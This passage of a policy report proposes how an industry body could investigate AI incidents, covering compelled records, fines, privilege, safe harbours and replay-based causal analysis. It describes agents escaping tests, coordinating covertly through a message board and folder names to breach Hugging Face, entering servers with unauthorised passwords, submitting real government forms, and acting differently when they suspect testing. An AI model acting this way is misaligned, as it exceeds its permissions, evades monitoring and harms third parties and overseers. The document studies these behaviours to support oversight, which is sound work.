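
It would also do nothing about a model that the company never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Thomas would have the tests cover internal use too, so the body could instead suspend the model or the kind of test under investigation. After the takeover of OpenAI's software service in July, for example, it could have stopped all cyber evaluations until OpenAI handed over the logs. This would delay the company's research but not affect its customers, and it would end as soon as the records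 arrived. It seems the best substitute for FINRA's bar. Thomas would leave substantial fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor, but a short stop to internal tests is mild enough for the body itself to order.

FINRA's power over individuals is harder to copy. Brokers need a registration to work, but an AI engineer needs no licence and can find another job within weeks. Thomas suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off evaluations, and the body could suspend the licence of any officer who refused to testify. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June would probably not have had such a licence. To reach staff like them, the body could require members to make their employees available and to take anyone who refuses off frontier work. Witnesses might have a constitutional right to refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, depending on how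 closely the body is tied to the government.

Fines are simpler, but they have to be large. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, a fine of $1 million a day is about 0.9% of daily revenue. If the company withheld its logs for a month, it would pay $30 million, less than a thousandth of its annual revenue. If the logs were likely to support a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions, paying the fine would be cheaper than handing them over.

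The same fine would ruin a small developer:

| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | $1 million a day as a share of daily revenue | A fine of 5% of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $110 million | 0.9% | $5.5 million a day |
| $1 billion | $2.7 million | 37% | $137,000 a day |
| $50 million | $137,000 | 730% | $6,800 a day |

A percentage of revenue is therefore fairer than a fixed sum. It doesn't work for a company that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, but the body could then base the percentage on the company's spending on computing power, which would have to be measured anyway for Thomas's funding levy.

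FINRA's *Sanctions Guidelines* set the fine for a midsize or large firm that fails to respond at $50,000 or more, with no upper limit. The starting amount would have little effect on a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in $50,000 in about 40 seconds. The European Union's AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover for withholding information, which would be $1.2 billion for this company. A daily fine of $1 million would take more than three years to reach that amount, and a daily fine of 5% of daily revenue would take about seven months.

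Even then, a company might pay the fines to hide something serious. Daily fines are probably best against delay, and suspension is better against a company that has decided not to answer. When setting safety measures, the body could also assume the worst that any missing records might plausibly show, so that withholding a log never leads to lighter restrictions on a model.

### The powers of other investigators

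FINRA is one of several models, each with its own legal basis. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), another private body under the SEC, oversees the auditors of listed companies and gets its powers from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The electricity body NERC works under the Federal Power Act and its supervisor's regulations. Title 49 of the US Code sets out the NTSB's powers. The former Cyber Safety Review Board relied only on Executive Order 14028, while the EU's AI Office uses the European Commission's powers under the AI Act.

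| Body | Legal source | What it can demand | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 105(b) | Testimony, audit papers and other documents from registered firms and their staff | It can suspend or bar the person, or suspend or revoke the firm's registration |
| NERC | Federal Power Act, section 215; 18 CFR 39.2 | Information from users, owners and operators of the main power grid, as its rules specify | It has no subpoena, but its supervisor does under section 307 |
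| NTSB | 49 U.S. Code, sections 1113 and 1134 | Witnesses and evidence by subpoena; entry to accident sites; inspection of records and facilities | It can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (abolished) | Executive Order 14028, section 5 | Nothing; it had no subpoena and depended on cooperation | No sanction |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Documents and information from providers of general-purpose models; access to the model, including source code | The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

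The European powers fit AI best because they include access to the model, but Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for testimony. An investigator who relied on them could evaluate the model behind an incident and read the company's answers, but could not question an engineer under oath about why a test had continued after an alarm.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a similar regime for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in this document would be an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. To find the root cause, the agency could demand documents and technical results, test the model extensively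 from outside, and get some access to its internal workings ("white-box" access). Ortega expects white-box access mainly to speed up the testing, since no tool can yet reliably explain why a model produced a given output. The agency could then order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Ortega defends these powers by comparing them to those of other investigators, such as nuclear investigators, who interview key staff and read a plant's operating logs. The main weakness of his regime is that it covers only publicly released models. He notes that companies could in principle write the same document for internal use. Without this extension, the agency would have had no claim to most of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face.

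### Where membership ends

A rule like 8210 binds only members and their people, and much of the evidence about an AI incident belongs to others.

Cloud hosts are the easiest case. A developer that rents servers still controls the prompts and transcripts on them, so the body can demand those from the developer. But the developer may not control the host's own records, such as its network traffic and the hours each machine ran, which could expose a developer that had deleted its logs. When the host is also a frontier developer, as Google is, the body could use the host's membership to demand these records, though the statute should make clear that membership covers the cloud business.

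Outside evaluators may have the only copy of a test's settings. The body could bar members from hiring any evaluator that has not agreed to answer its questions, which would give commercial testers a strong reason to agree. It could not put this pressure on the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a foreign government. FINRA's *8210. Provision of Information and Testimony and Inspection and Copying of Books*, an earlier text of the rule, let FINRA use its powers to help a foreign regulator's investigation if the two had an agreement to exchange information. A similar agreement with the institute would benefit both sides, because the institute tests American models but cannot compel their developers to explain what it finds.

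Victims usually want to know what happened and will often help. But a victim may be preparing a lawsuit, or may worry about showing its customers' data to a body that its attacker helps fund. The investigators should ask first and limit the request to the hours of the intrusion.

The body would need testimony from former employees, because AI researchers change jobs often and someone who ignored a warning may have left before the investigation starts. FINRA keeps jurisdiction over people who have left if it files a complaint within two years of their registration ending. This works because most of them want to be able to return. A former AI engineer with no licence would have less reason to cooperate. The body could at least prohibit members from using confidentiality agreements to stop former staff from talking to investigators.

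In Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not be members. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a foreign company's model in the United States unless the body had certified the American version. The body could suspend that certificate if the developer withheld its records. The threat of suspension might persuade a company with many American customers to hand them over, but one with few might leave the market instead. A developer's own government might also forbid it to send the logs abroad.

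Open-weight models are the hardest gap to close because anyone can download and run them. The developer never sees what a downloaded copy does, so only the company running it has the logs. Thomas would put those companies under the supervisor's rules and keep them out of the SRO. He also suggests that the supervisor keep a registry of approved open-weight models. Registration could include a duty to keep logs and produce them after an incident, but anyone who downloaded a model without registering would avoid these duties.

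### How the supervisor's subpoena could help

The PCAOB can ask anyone for documents or testimony, including the companies whose accounts its members audit, and if they decline, it can ask the SEC to issue a subpoena. An AI body could do the same. The chief investigator would first make a voluntary request. If the recipient refused, the investigator would send the supervisor a draft subpoena with reasons for each item. The supervisor would check the draft and issue the subpoena in its own name. A recipient who still refused would have to defend the refusal in federal court.

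The legal test for enforcing an agency's demand for information is easy to meet. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand is enforceable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A recipient with good lawyers can still contest a subpoena for months. The supervisor should therefore be able to order third parties to preserve their records on the first day of an investigation, since such an order is easy to obey and disputes about disclosure can be settled later.

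A subpoena would help against members too. If the largest developer ignored the body's demand because it doubted the body would expel it, the supervisor could issue the same demand as a subpoena, which a court could enforce.

This depends on which agency Congress chooses. The SEC has subpoena power over securities matters but little knowledge of AI. The renamed CAISSI has the knowledge, but it grew out of a standards agency with no regulatory role, so Congress would have to give it subpoena power. A supervisor that answers to the president might decline to pursue a company the president likes. Requiring the supervisor to decide within about five days, and to give written reasons for any refusal, would make such favoritism harder to hide.

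The Cato Institute would give the agency an even larger role, arguing that any decision that compels disclosure should stay with a federal agency or take effect only after prompt, independent review by one. This is a reasonable concern, because a private body that can make a competitor hand over its files has a power that normally belongs to the state. But if an agency had to review every request for a log, investigators would lose the speed that is the main reason for having an SRO. A better compromise is to let demands to members take effect at once and have the agency review any serious penalty for refusing. For third parties, who never agreed to the body's rules and have no vote in it, the agency should decide on demands from the start.

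### A sample demand

Suppose that the AI body had existed in July 2026 and had opened a case when OpenAI discovered the takeover of its software service on 5 July. Its first demand, which it could have sent on Monday 6 July, might have asked for these records:

| Record | Period | Format | Due at noon on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all test runs whose agents could reach the service, with the model version and the number of agents | 22 June to 6 July | Spreadsheet | 8 July |
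| Every alarm or staff report that an agent had reached the internet or another agent without permission, with the names of those who received it | 1 May to 6 July | Original tickets and messages | 8 July |
| Login, administrator and network logs of the service, and any copy made before the rebuild | 22 June to 6 July | Original files with time stamps and hashes | 10 July |
| The transcript of every agent that wrote to the service | 22 June to 6 July | Original files, including chains of thought and rejected tool calls | 13 July |
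| Messages between the responders and their managers about the takeover and about resuming the tests | 5 July to the day of the answer | Full export with attachments | 13 July |

The demand would also require two people to testify on 9 July: the responder who discovered the takeover and the manager with authority to resume testing. If a requested record did not exist, OpenAI would have to send a signed explanation, as FINRA requires. It would also list anything it withheld as privileged. OpenAI could object to an item within 24 hours, and one of the independent governors would rule on the objection within two days. Meanwhile, OpenAI would preserve the disputed records and deliver the others on time.

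The second item would have mattered most, because its dates cover both the sighting of 26 May and the alarm of 27 June. An investigator who received a complete answer would have learned of both on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI might not have answered completely, because it would have had only two days to find a report that had never reached its leaders. The testimony would have given the investigator a second chance to hear of that report.

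The fourth item might cover thousands of very long transcripts. If the list of test runs showed this, the investigator could ask for them in stages, starting with those from the agents that were active when somebody took control of the service.

### When a demand becomes a general search

Each item in the sample has some link to the takeover. The transcripts come from agents that used the compromised service, and the messages concern the response to it. The request for alarms is the widest, since it covers the whole company and begins two months earlier. It is acceptable because it covers only the alarms and reports, which are few, and not the logs behind them. A demand for all staff messages since May, or for the transcripts of all agents since January, would be a general search, because the investigator would be looking for new incidents instead of trying to explain a known one.

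FINRA's staff don't have to prove that what they demand is relevant. This freedom is easier to defend when the records are a broker's bank statements than when they describe an unreleased model or contain the conversations of millions of users. The AI body should therefore have to name the known fact that connects each item to the incident. In the earlier example of an agent that puts false answers on a visa form, the investigator could ask for every session in which the agent submitted that form, but not for everything the same users had ever typed.

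Under a strict rule, the investigator could not have asked for the agents' message board by name on 6 July, because it would not have known the board existed. The investigator should be able to make wider demands as the case develops. If the first transcripts mentioned the board, a second demand could cover every agent that had used it, including agents in unrelated tests.

The investigator should also be allowed to take a small random sample of the company's transcripts from outside the known incident, to check whether the behaviour is more common than the incident suggests. If it occurs in 1% of those transcripts, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Finding even one would give the investigator reason to ask for more transcripts.

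## Protecting secrets, users and candid reporting

After a few cases, an investigator with these powers would hold unreleased research, working cyberattacks and private conversations. A leak could do more harm than the incident under investigation. Members would also worry that a plaintiff or prosecutor might obtain the same material through a court.

Practical safeguards reduce the risk of leaks. Lawful disclosure calls for a use restriction, a legal limit on the purposes for which anyone may later use information given to investigators.

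### Trade secrets and model weights

US law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Training methods and the design of an unreleased model would usually qualify. They remain trade secrets if the company gives them to investigators in confidence, so the need to protect them is a poor reason to refuse an investigator's demand.

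But some of the usual protections would not cover a private body. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal secrets they learn at work, so Congress would have to extend it to cover the body's staff. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private organisations, but it would apply to documents the body passed to its supervisor. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the statute creating the body could confirm that the exemption covers these documents.

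Federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who told the AI body about a near miss might not be protected, because the body is private and the near miss may not have broken any law. The statute should expressly protect such reports.

Model weights need stricter protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The member can keep the weights and run the preserved model in an isolated room while investigators choose the inputs. It can also split the encryption key with the industry body, so neither can open the preserved copy alone. If export controls cover the model, showing the technology to a foreign investigator may count as an export, even inside the United States.

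### Hazardous and classified material

The logs of a cyberattack can contain instructions for repeating it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that sharing information about security vulnerabilities is risky, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. After the Hugging Face breach, other developers needed to know that agents could send messages through folder names, but they did not need the exploit code. The body could circulate the finding about folder names at once and send the code only to the maker of the vulnerable software.

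Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, unlike a software flaw, which becomes less dangerous once users install the fix. Investigators should keep such instructions in a separate vault and put only a short description in the working file. No general US law makes dangerous technical text secret, but the government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as restricting nuclear weapons design information regardless of who produced it. A model's output could therefore fall under the act as soon as the model generates it.

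An investigation may involve classified records when a member runs its models for the military or an intelligence agency. Investigators would need security clearances and a specific need to see the records, and the body would need an approved facility with a government sponsor. Clearances can take months, so the body should get a few investigators cleared in advance. Those investigators could give their colleagues an unclassified account of the failure. The body could not overrule an agency that refused access, but the supervisor could take the dispute to the White House.

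### Customers' conversations

Many control incidents happen in tests that involve no customers. But when an agent in a released product causes one, the evidence may include users' messages to the agent.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from revealing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions that include a customer's consent but not an ordinary civil subpoena. It is unclear how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot, where the other party is the company's own model. If it does cover them, a member might not be allowed to hand them over when the body demands them. The supervisor's subpoena might fail too, since the government usually needs a warrant for contents.

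The act is less strict about account records such as login times. A company may give these to a private party more freely than to the government. The AI body would benefit from this unless a court decided that it was really an arm of the government.

Congress could settle the matter with an exception for incident investigations, limited to the sessions connected to the incident. Members could also ask for consent in their terms of use, though few customers would read the clause. In either case, the member should replace names and account numbers with codes before investigators see the text. Courts already use this method. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. People often tell a chatbot enough to identify themselves even without those details, so investigators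 should also have to keep the text on secure machines and delete it when their case and any appeals end.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates another conflict for members with European users. A company needs a legal basis for giving personal data to the body, and a duty under American law does not count as a "legal obligation". The company might instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it would also have to meet separate rules for sending the data to the United States. If the AI body copied FINRA and accepted no excuse based on foreign data law, a member could be fined by the body for withholding data, or fined in Europe up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for sending it. The member's European staff could avoid much of this conflict by removing personal details before the data left Europe. If the body needed to know identities, it could ask a European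 regulator for help.

A developer with a no-retention contract may have no conversation to hand over. A private contract cannot override a legal duty to keep records, so the body could require a minimal log whenever an agent acts on outside systems. It would list the time, the tool and the destination but omit the conversation. The log might show that an agent had entered a server, but not why. A hospital that bought the contract to protect its patients could keep the full logs itself and release the relevant part after an incident.

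### Lawyers' communications and the risk of waiver

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who saw an alarm has to say so under oath even if she also told the company's lawyer. A related rule protects "work product", meaning material prepared for expected litigation.

Companies often have their lawyers hire the technical experts after a breach, partly in the hope that these rules will cover the experts' report. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers in this way. This does not always protect the report. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without litigation.

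If such a report really is privileged and contains the best available analysis of an incident, the company might want to share it with the AI body. But privilege depends on confidentiality, and nearly all federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company that waives a privilege for a regulator waives it for everyone else. By sharing the report with investigators, the company could lose the right to withhold it from people suing over the incident, usually even if the body had agreed to keep it confidential. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to share nothing privileged.

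Only a statute can reliably let companies share privileged documents with the industry body without losing the privilege against others. Congress already gives banks this protection when they share such documents with their regulators. It did something similar for medical errors, and the U.S. Code says a permitted disclosure "shall not be treated as a waiver". A statute for the AI body would need the same rule, and it would have to bind state courts and cover any later transfer to the supervisor or to a government investigation board. Sharing should remain voluntary, because employees would be less honest with the company's lawyers if the body could demand legal advice.

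### Keeping a member's secrets from its rivals

Frontier developers already share some sensitive information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum reports concrete improvements from the first year but does not describe any. Earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

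A list of permitted purposes is hard to enforce. One of the nine purposes is the safe development of models, which includes generating training data to fix known safety gaps. A company that learns how a rival's model fails could use the lesson to make its own product better as well as safer, and this would be hard to prove. Limiting who sees the information is more reliable. Investigators would already work under the independent governors, without seconded staff. The remaining risk comes when the technical committees help draft a rule based on a case and the full board votes on it.

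For that stage, the chief investigator could write a short paper describing only the failure and the proposed remedy. After the Hugging Face breach, the investigator might have described the messages in folder names and proposed that monitoring software read any names agents create. The committee would not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model. The company could have three days to mark trade secrets in the draft, and an independent governor would decide whether to remove them. The supervisor would receive the evidence in a confidential annex so it could check whether the facts supported the rule. Removing the company's name would achieve little, because with a dozen members the others could often guess it.

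The investigators' own software could also leak secrets. Investigators who follow the federal advice to cross-check their analysis with another family of models will often need a model from a competitor of the company under investigation. An investigator who sent OpenAI's logs to Claude through Anthropic's ordinary service, for example, would put them on a competitor's systems. The body should run such models on servers it controls, under a contract that gives the developer no access to the inputs. If no competitor agreed, the body could use an open-weight model, though it might miss more if it is weaker.

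### What existing laws protect

US law contains several compromises between learning from accidents and letting people sue over them, and the NTSB's is the simplest. The U.S. Code bars any part of the agency's accident report from use in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. This bar does not mention criminal trials. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the report as the one containing the board's determinations, including the probable cause, so the investigators' separate factual reports remain admissible. Plaintiffs can rely on the facts the NTSB gathered, but they need their own experts to argue about the cause.

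A court can let a party obtain a cockpit recording if a judge has reviewed it privately and decided that the party cannot get a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and keep it under seal. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* is more relevant to near misses. It bars the NTSB from releasing safety information volunteered outside an accident investigation if releasing it would discourage others from volunteering the same kind.

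The audit regulator PCAOB has a broader privilege. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations and disciplinary proceedings*, documents prepared or received by the board, or specifically for it, in an investigation are confidential and exempt from civil discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. Plaintiffs can still ask the audit firm for its ordinary working papers. The PCAOB can share its files with the SEC and some other authorities, which must also keep them privileged. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* warns that such sharing has threatened the privilege, so an AI statute should state that documents stay protected when they are shared.

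The PCAOB also keeps its disciplinary proceedings secret, and an AI body should not copy that. Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program* criticizes this secrecy for giving people a false impression of how active the board is, and notes that the board itself asked Congress to open the proceedings. An AI body could keep its interviews confidential and still hold a public hearing when it proposes to fine a member.

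Medicine has the most detailed protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a voluntary programme in which hospitals and doctors send information about medical errors to outside patient safety organisations, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008). An analysis that a hospital prepares for this purpose and sends to one of these organisations is privileged in federal, state and local proceedings. The hospital's original records are not privileged, even if it sends copies. A criminal court can use the analysis only after a judge has read it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

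The act also forbids employers from punishing people who report in good faith, and it sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure that identifies someone. The AI body could adopt both provisions, with a much larger penalty. But it could not copy the privilege exactly, because the act keeps protected analyses out of administrative rulemaking, and the body would need to show its analysis to the supervisor to justify a new rule.

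Congress has to make any privilege for review documents explicit. An earlier law on peer review of doctors did not include one, and The Federal Lawyer (2013) reports that some courts concluded that Congress had decided against it. A confidentiality clause in the AI body's own rulebook would be even weaker in court.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots and others who report safety problems. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports to punish them, except for information about accidents and crimes. Under FAA policy, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also avoid the penalty if the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still prove the violation with other evidence, such as radar data, and record it. The limits on the FAA do not bind private plaintiffs,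 although they may be unable to tell who wrote a report.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. They attribute some of the trust in it to the role of NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so legal protection alone is not enough. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI, where the details of an incident could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. The AI body could have an outside organisation receive employees' reports and remove identifying details before passing the reports on.

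### The dispute over a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties or liability if it reports promptly and fully. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* why companies want one. A candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and this information could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps prevent the next incident.

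In one incident, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. If such a report led straight to a lawsuit, other companies might say less about their own incidents.

Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may also deliberately keep fewer records when they fear litigation. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. The physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, and AI companies may behave differently. GovAI sensibly recommends piloting safe harbours first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS,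 proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a deposit that developers would get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

The Frontier Model Forum wants further protection. It argues that companies will share less if sharing information can trigger a duty to report, and that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. This may be true of minor events, but voluntary reporting of serious ones would leave too much to the company's discretion. OpenAI, for example, could have chosen whether to share information about the takeover of its software service on 5 July. A better rule is that sharing information neither creates a duty to report nor removes one.

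The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could let a negligent company avoid paying for the harm it caused. Suppose a developer skips an obvious precaution and its agents destroy a small firm's data. Prompt reporting does not repair the damage, and if the safe harbour blocks the lawsuit or hides the evidence, the small firm bears the cost. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a framework in which the evaluator could not block a model's release. It treats liability for severe harm as the backstop, with no blanket safe harbour.

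Exposure can also make companies more careful before an incident. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The requirement may have deterred unsafe practices, and a promise of immunity could have weakened that effect. Kesari also found that where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A safe harbour with a carelessly drafted exception would probably lead to similar behaviour.

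### A middle design

Companies mostly fear the documents they would write for the investigators, while victims mostly need records that already existed. The law can treat the two differently:

1. Nobody may obtain or use a company's report to the body, the investigators' interviews or their analysis in a lawsuit for damages.
2. Courts can still order the company to produce its original records. Sending a copy to the body does not protect them.
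3. The body publishes its factual findings separately from its analysis of causes, and courts may admit the factual findings.
4. A company that reports on time and answers fully pays a reduced fine, or none, for violations it has reported. It still owes compensation to anyone it harmed.
5. A company that knowingly conceals an incident, destroys records or lies to investigators loses its protection under the first and fourth rules. Employees who spoke honestly keep theirs.
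6. A prosecutor can use protected material only after a private review by a judge, under the same test as in medicine.
7. The body and its supervisor may use all the material to write rules or stop an immediate danger. The body's enforcement staff may not use the interviews, but they can demand the original records.

Suppose that these rules had applied in July 2026 and Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the breach:

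| Evidence | Could Hugging Face use it? |
|---|---|
| The agents' transcripts and message board | Yes, it could demand them from OpenAI |
| Staff messages from 27 June about letting the test continue | Yes, unless they were requests for legal advice |
| OpenAI's report to the AI body | No |
| An engineer's interview with investigators | No, but its lawyers could question the engineer under oath |
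| The investigators' published timeline | Yes |
| Their opinion on why staff missed the warnings | No, it would need its own expert |

Hugging Face could replace most of what it would lose, because it has engineers and its own server logs. An ordinary user whose private images an agent had leaked would be worse off, because they could not pay experts to read more than a thousand long transcripts. To help such a user, the published facts should include dates, affected systems and the warnings the company received, in enough detail to start a case.

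A plaintiff could also read the published analysis and use it to decide which records to request. If the law forbade this, as companies may want, courts would have to trace how each piece of evidence came to light. Such disputes can ruin a strong case. Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair were overturned because his testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The AI statute should protect the documents themselves but let people use what they learn to find other evidence.

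A company might try to put its most damaging facts only in the protected report. A hospital tried something similar, but in 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that it could not treat reports of medical incidents as privileged when state law already required it to make them. The AI body could prevent this by requiring members to keep ordinary records of alarms, test settings and decisions to continue a test. Because courts could obtain these records, engineers may still avoid writing down their doubts, though this design makes them freer to speak to investigators.

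The exclusion for concealment depends on whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, for example, some staff knew about the message board long before the company's leaders understood the problem. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, companies would have a reason to keep them uninformed. The reporting deadline should therefore start when anyone responsible for the test or its security learns the relevant facts. A company that misses the deadline through confusion should lose the reduced fine, but its report and interviews should stay protected. Only a deliberate decision to hide the event should remove that protection too.

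Slow detection is harder to judge. Anthropic did not know about its model's false police tip for weeks, so it could not have been concealing it during that time. But a company that expected trouble could avoid a deadline by not looking for incidents. To qualify for the reduced fine, members should have to run the monitoring the body requires and search their old logs when another member reports a new kind of failure.

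## Establishing causes and publishing the findings

Once investigators have the records, they can put the events in order. Other developers can learn little from this timeline until someone works out why the events happened.

### From a timeline to causes

Suppose a company is testing whether an agent can repair faulty software. The agent fails several times, finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to enter a supplier's server, where it looks for the finished repair. An alert goes off ten minutes later, and staff stop the test after three hours.

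For each event, investigators ask what would have had to be different for the next one not to happen. Then they look for records that could prove their answer wrong. Their questions go beyond the agent's own actions:

| Question | Possible finding | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | It entered the supplier's server with a password nobody had given it | The supplier's login records |
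| What made this likely? | The task was impossible as written, and the scoring code checked only the final answer | The task and its instructions, the scoring code, training records, replay |
| What allowed it? | Agents could read the folder and reach outside servers, and the alert went to a mailbox nobody read | Permissions, network settings, the mailbox |
| Which management decisions left those conditions in place? | A manager postponed closing the network to meet a launch date, and nobody had the job of reading alerts | Risk decisions, staff messages, testimony |

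A finding that "the model misbehaved" answers only the first question. The only fix it suggests is retraining this model, and the next model may do the same thing if it gets the same impossible tasks. Other developers also can't tell from it whether their own models are at risk.

"A setting was wrong" is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't cover why the agent looked for a way out or why the setting stayed wrong. Closing the network would have stopped the agent this time, but an agent with the same tendency may find another way out. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the evaluator's mistake explains how the models could reach the internet, but not why they entered the systems of real organisations.

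Investigators usually find it hardest to establish what made the behaviour likely. After the Hugging Face breach, one researcher pointed out to METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they took assignments from strangers on a message board, but METR could not pursue it because training was outside the agreed scope. If the explanation is right, repairing the test would leave part of the problem in place. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that such investigations assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, which investigators cannot do without knowing those causes.

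Investigators also have to decide how far to trace the causes of management decisions. Almost any decision can be traced to commercial pressure, and a finding that competition caused the incident would help nobody. A practical limit is to include a decision only if the company could have chosen differently at the time and doing so would probably have prevented the event or reduced the harm.

Investigators also have to judge the decision by what people knew when they made it. A manager who had never heard of an agent misusing the network may have thought it routine to postpone the network change, even if that looks reckless after a break-in. If other staff had seen earlier attempts and not told the manager, the finding should be about how the company passes on warnings.

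### A replay test

Replay can test some of these explanations. In the example, investigators might suspect that the impossible task made the break-in more likely. They copy the test environment, replace the supplier's server with a harmless imitation, and run the preserved model 40 times under the original conditions. They then run it 40 more times, changing only the task, to one the model can solve. Before they start, they write down the number of runs and what counts as an attempted break-in, such as any attempt to log in with the password. The person who counts the attempts should see only the login records, so that they don't know which task the model had in each run.

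Suppose the behaviour appears in 12 of the 40 original runs (30%) and in 3 of the 40 changed runs (7.5%). The difference is 22.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for it is

0.225 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 40) = 0.225 ± 0.164,

or about 6 to 39 points. If the task made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance in about one of every 50 such experiments. The result therefore supports the claim that the impossible task made the behaviour more common in the replay, though the size of the effect is uncertain. With ten times as many runs and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 28 points.

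Investigators can learn less from this result about the incident itself. In 28 of the 40 original runs the agent did not try to break in, so the impossible task was not enough on its own to make it try. The experiment also can't rule out training as a cause, because every run used the same trained model. To test that, investigators could run earlier checkpoints under the original conditions and see when in training the behaviour became common. They can't use replays to find out why the manager left the network open.

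The changed task is not a complete fix, though the company might want to present it as one. A result of 3 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of break-in attempts from about 2% to 20%. Even at 7.5%, a test with 10,000 agents would produce about 750 attempts.

Investigators can also mislead themselves by trying many changes and reporting only the one that worked. If they test ten changes that have no effect, there is up to about an 18% chance that at least one will produce a gap this convincing. The report should therefore list every replay, including those that showed no effect.

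A model may also behave differently in a replay if it suspects a test. It might behave better than it did in the incident, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. The comparison may still be informative if the model is equally suspicious in both sets of runs, but the change between them might affect its suspicion. For example, an impossible task may look more like a trap than a solvable one, and then the 22.5 points would combine the effect of the task with the effect of the model's suspicion.

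Investigators can look for remarks about being tested in the chains of thought from both sets of runs, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. They can also compare the 30% with the rate in the logs of the original event. If only 1% of agents tried to break in then, the replay has probably failed to reproduce something important. Such suspicion is less of a problem when the original incident also happened in a test, since the model may have suspected a test then too.

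The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If 40 agents share a message board, one agent's idea can spread to the rest, so the 40 runs count as a single experiment. To replay an incident in which agents worked together, investigators would need many separate groups of agents, which could be very expensive.

Even a partial replay can be useful. When hackers forged login tokens to read Microsoft customers' email in 2023, the cybersecurity agency CISA could not repeat the forgery because it did not have the stolen key. Instead, it used its own tokens to imitate the email theft, and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in a particular log. This did not explain how the hackers got the key, but it meant anyone with access to that log could detect a similar attack.

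### How the NTSB separates facts from causes

Readers of an AI incident report need to know which statements come from the logs and which are the investigators' inferences. The NTSB separates the two. Under its rules (NTSB, 2022), it must establish the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident, use them to determine one or more probable causes, and then recommend changes. Its proceedings do not determine blame or liability.

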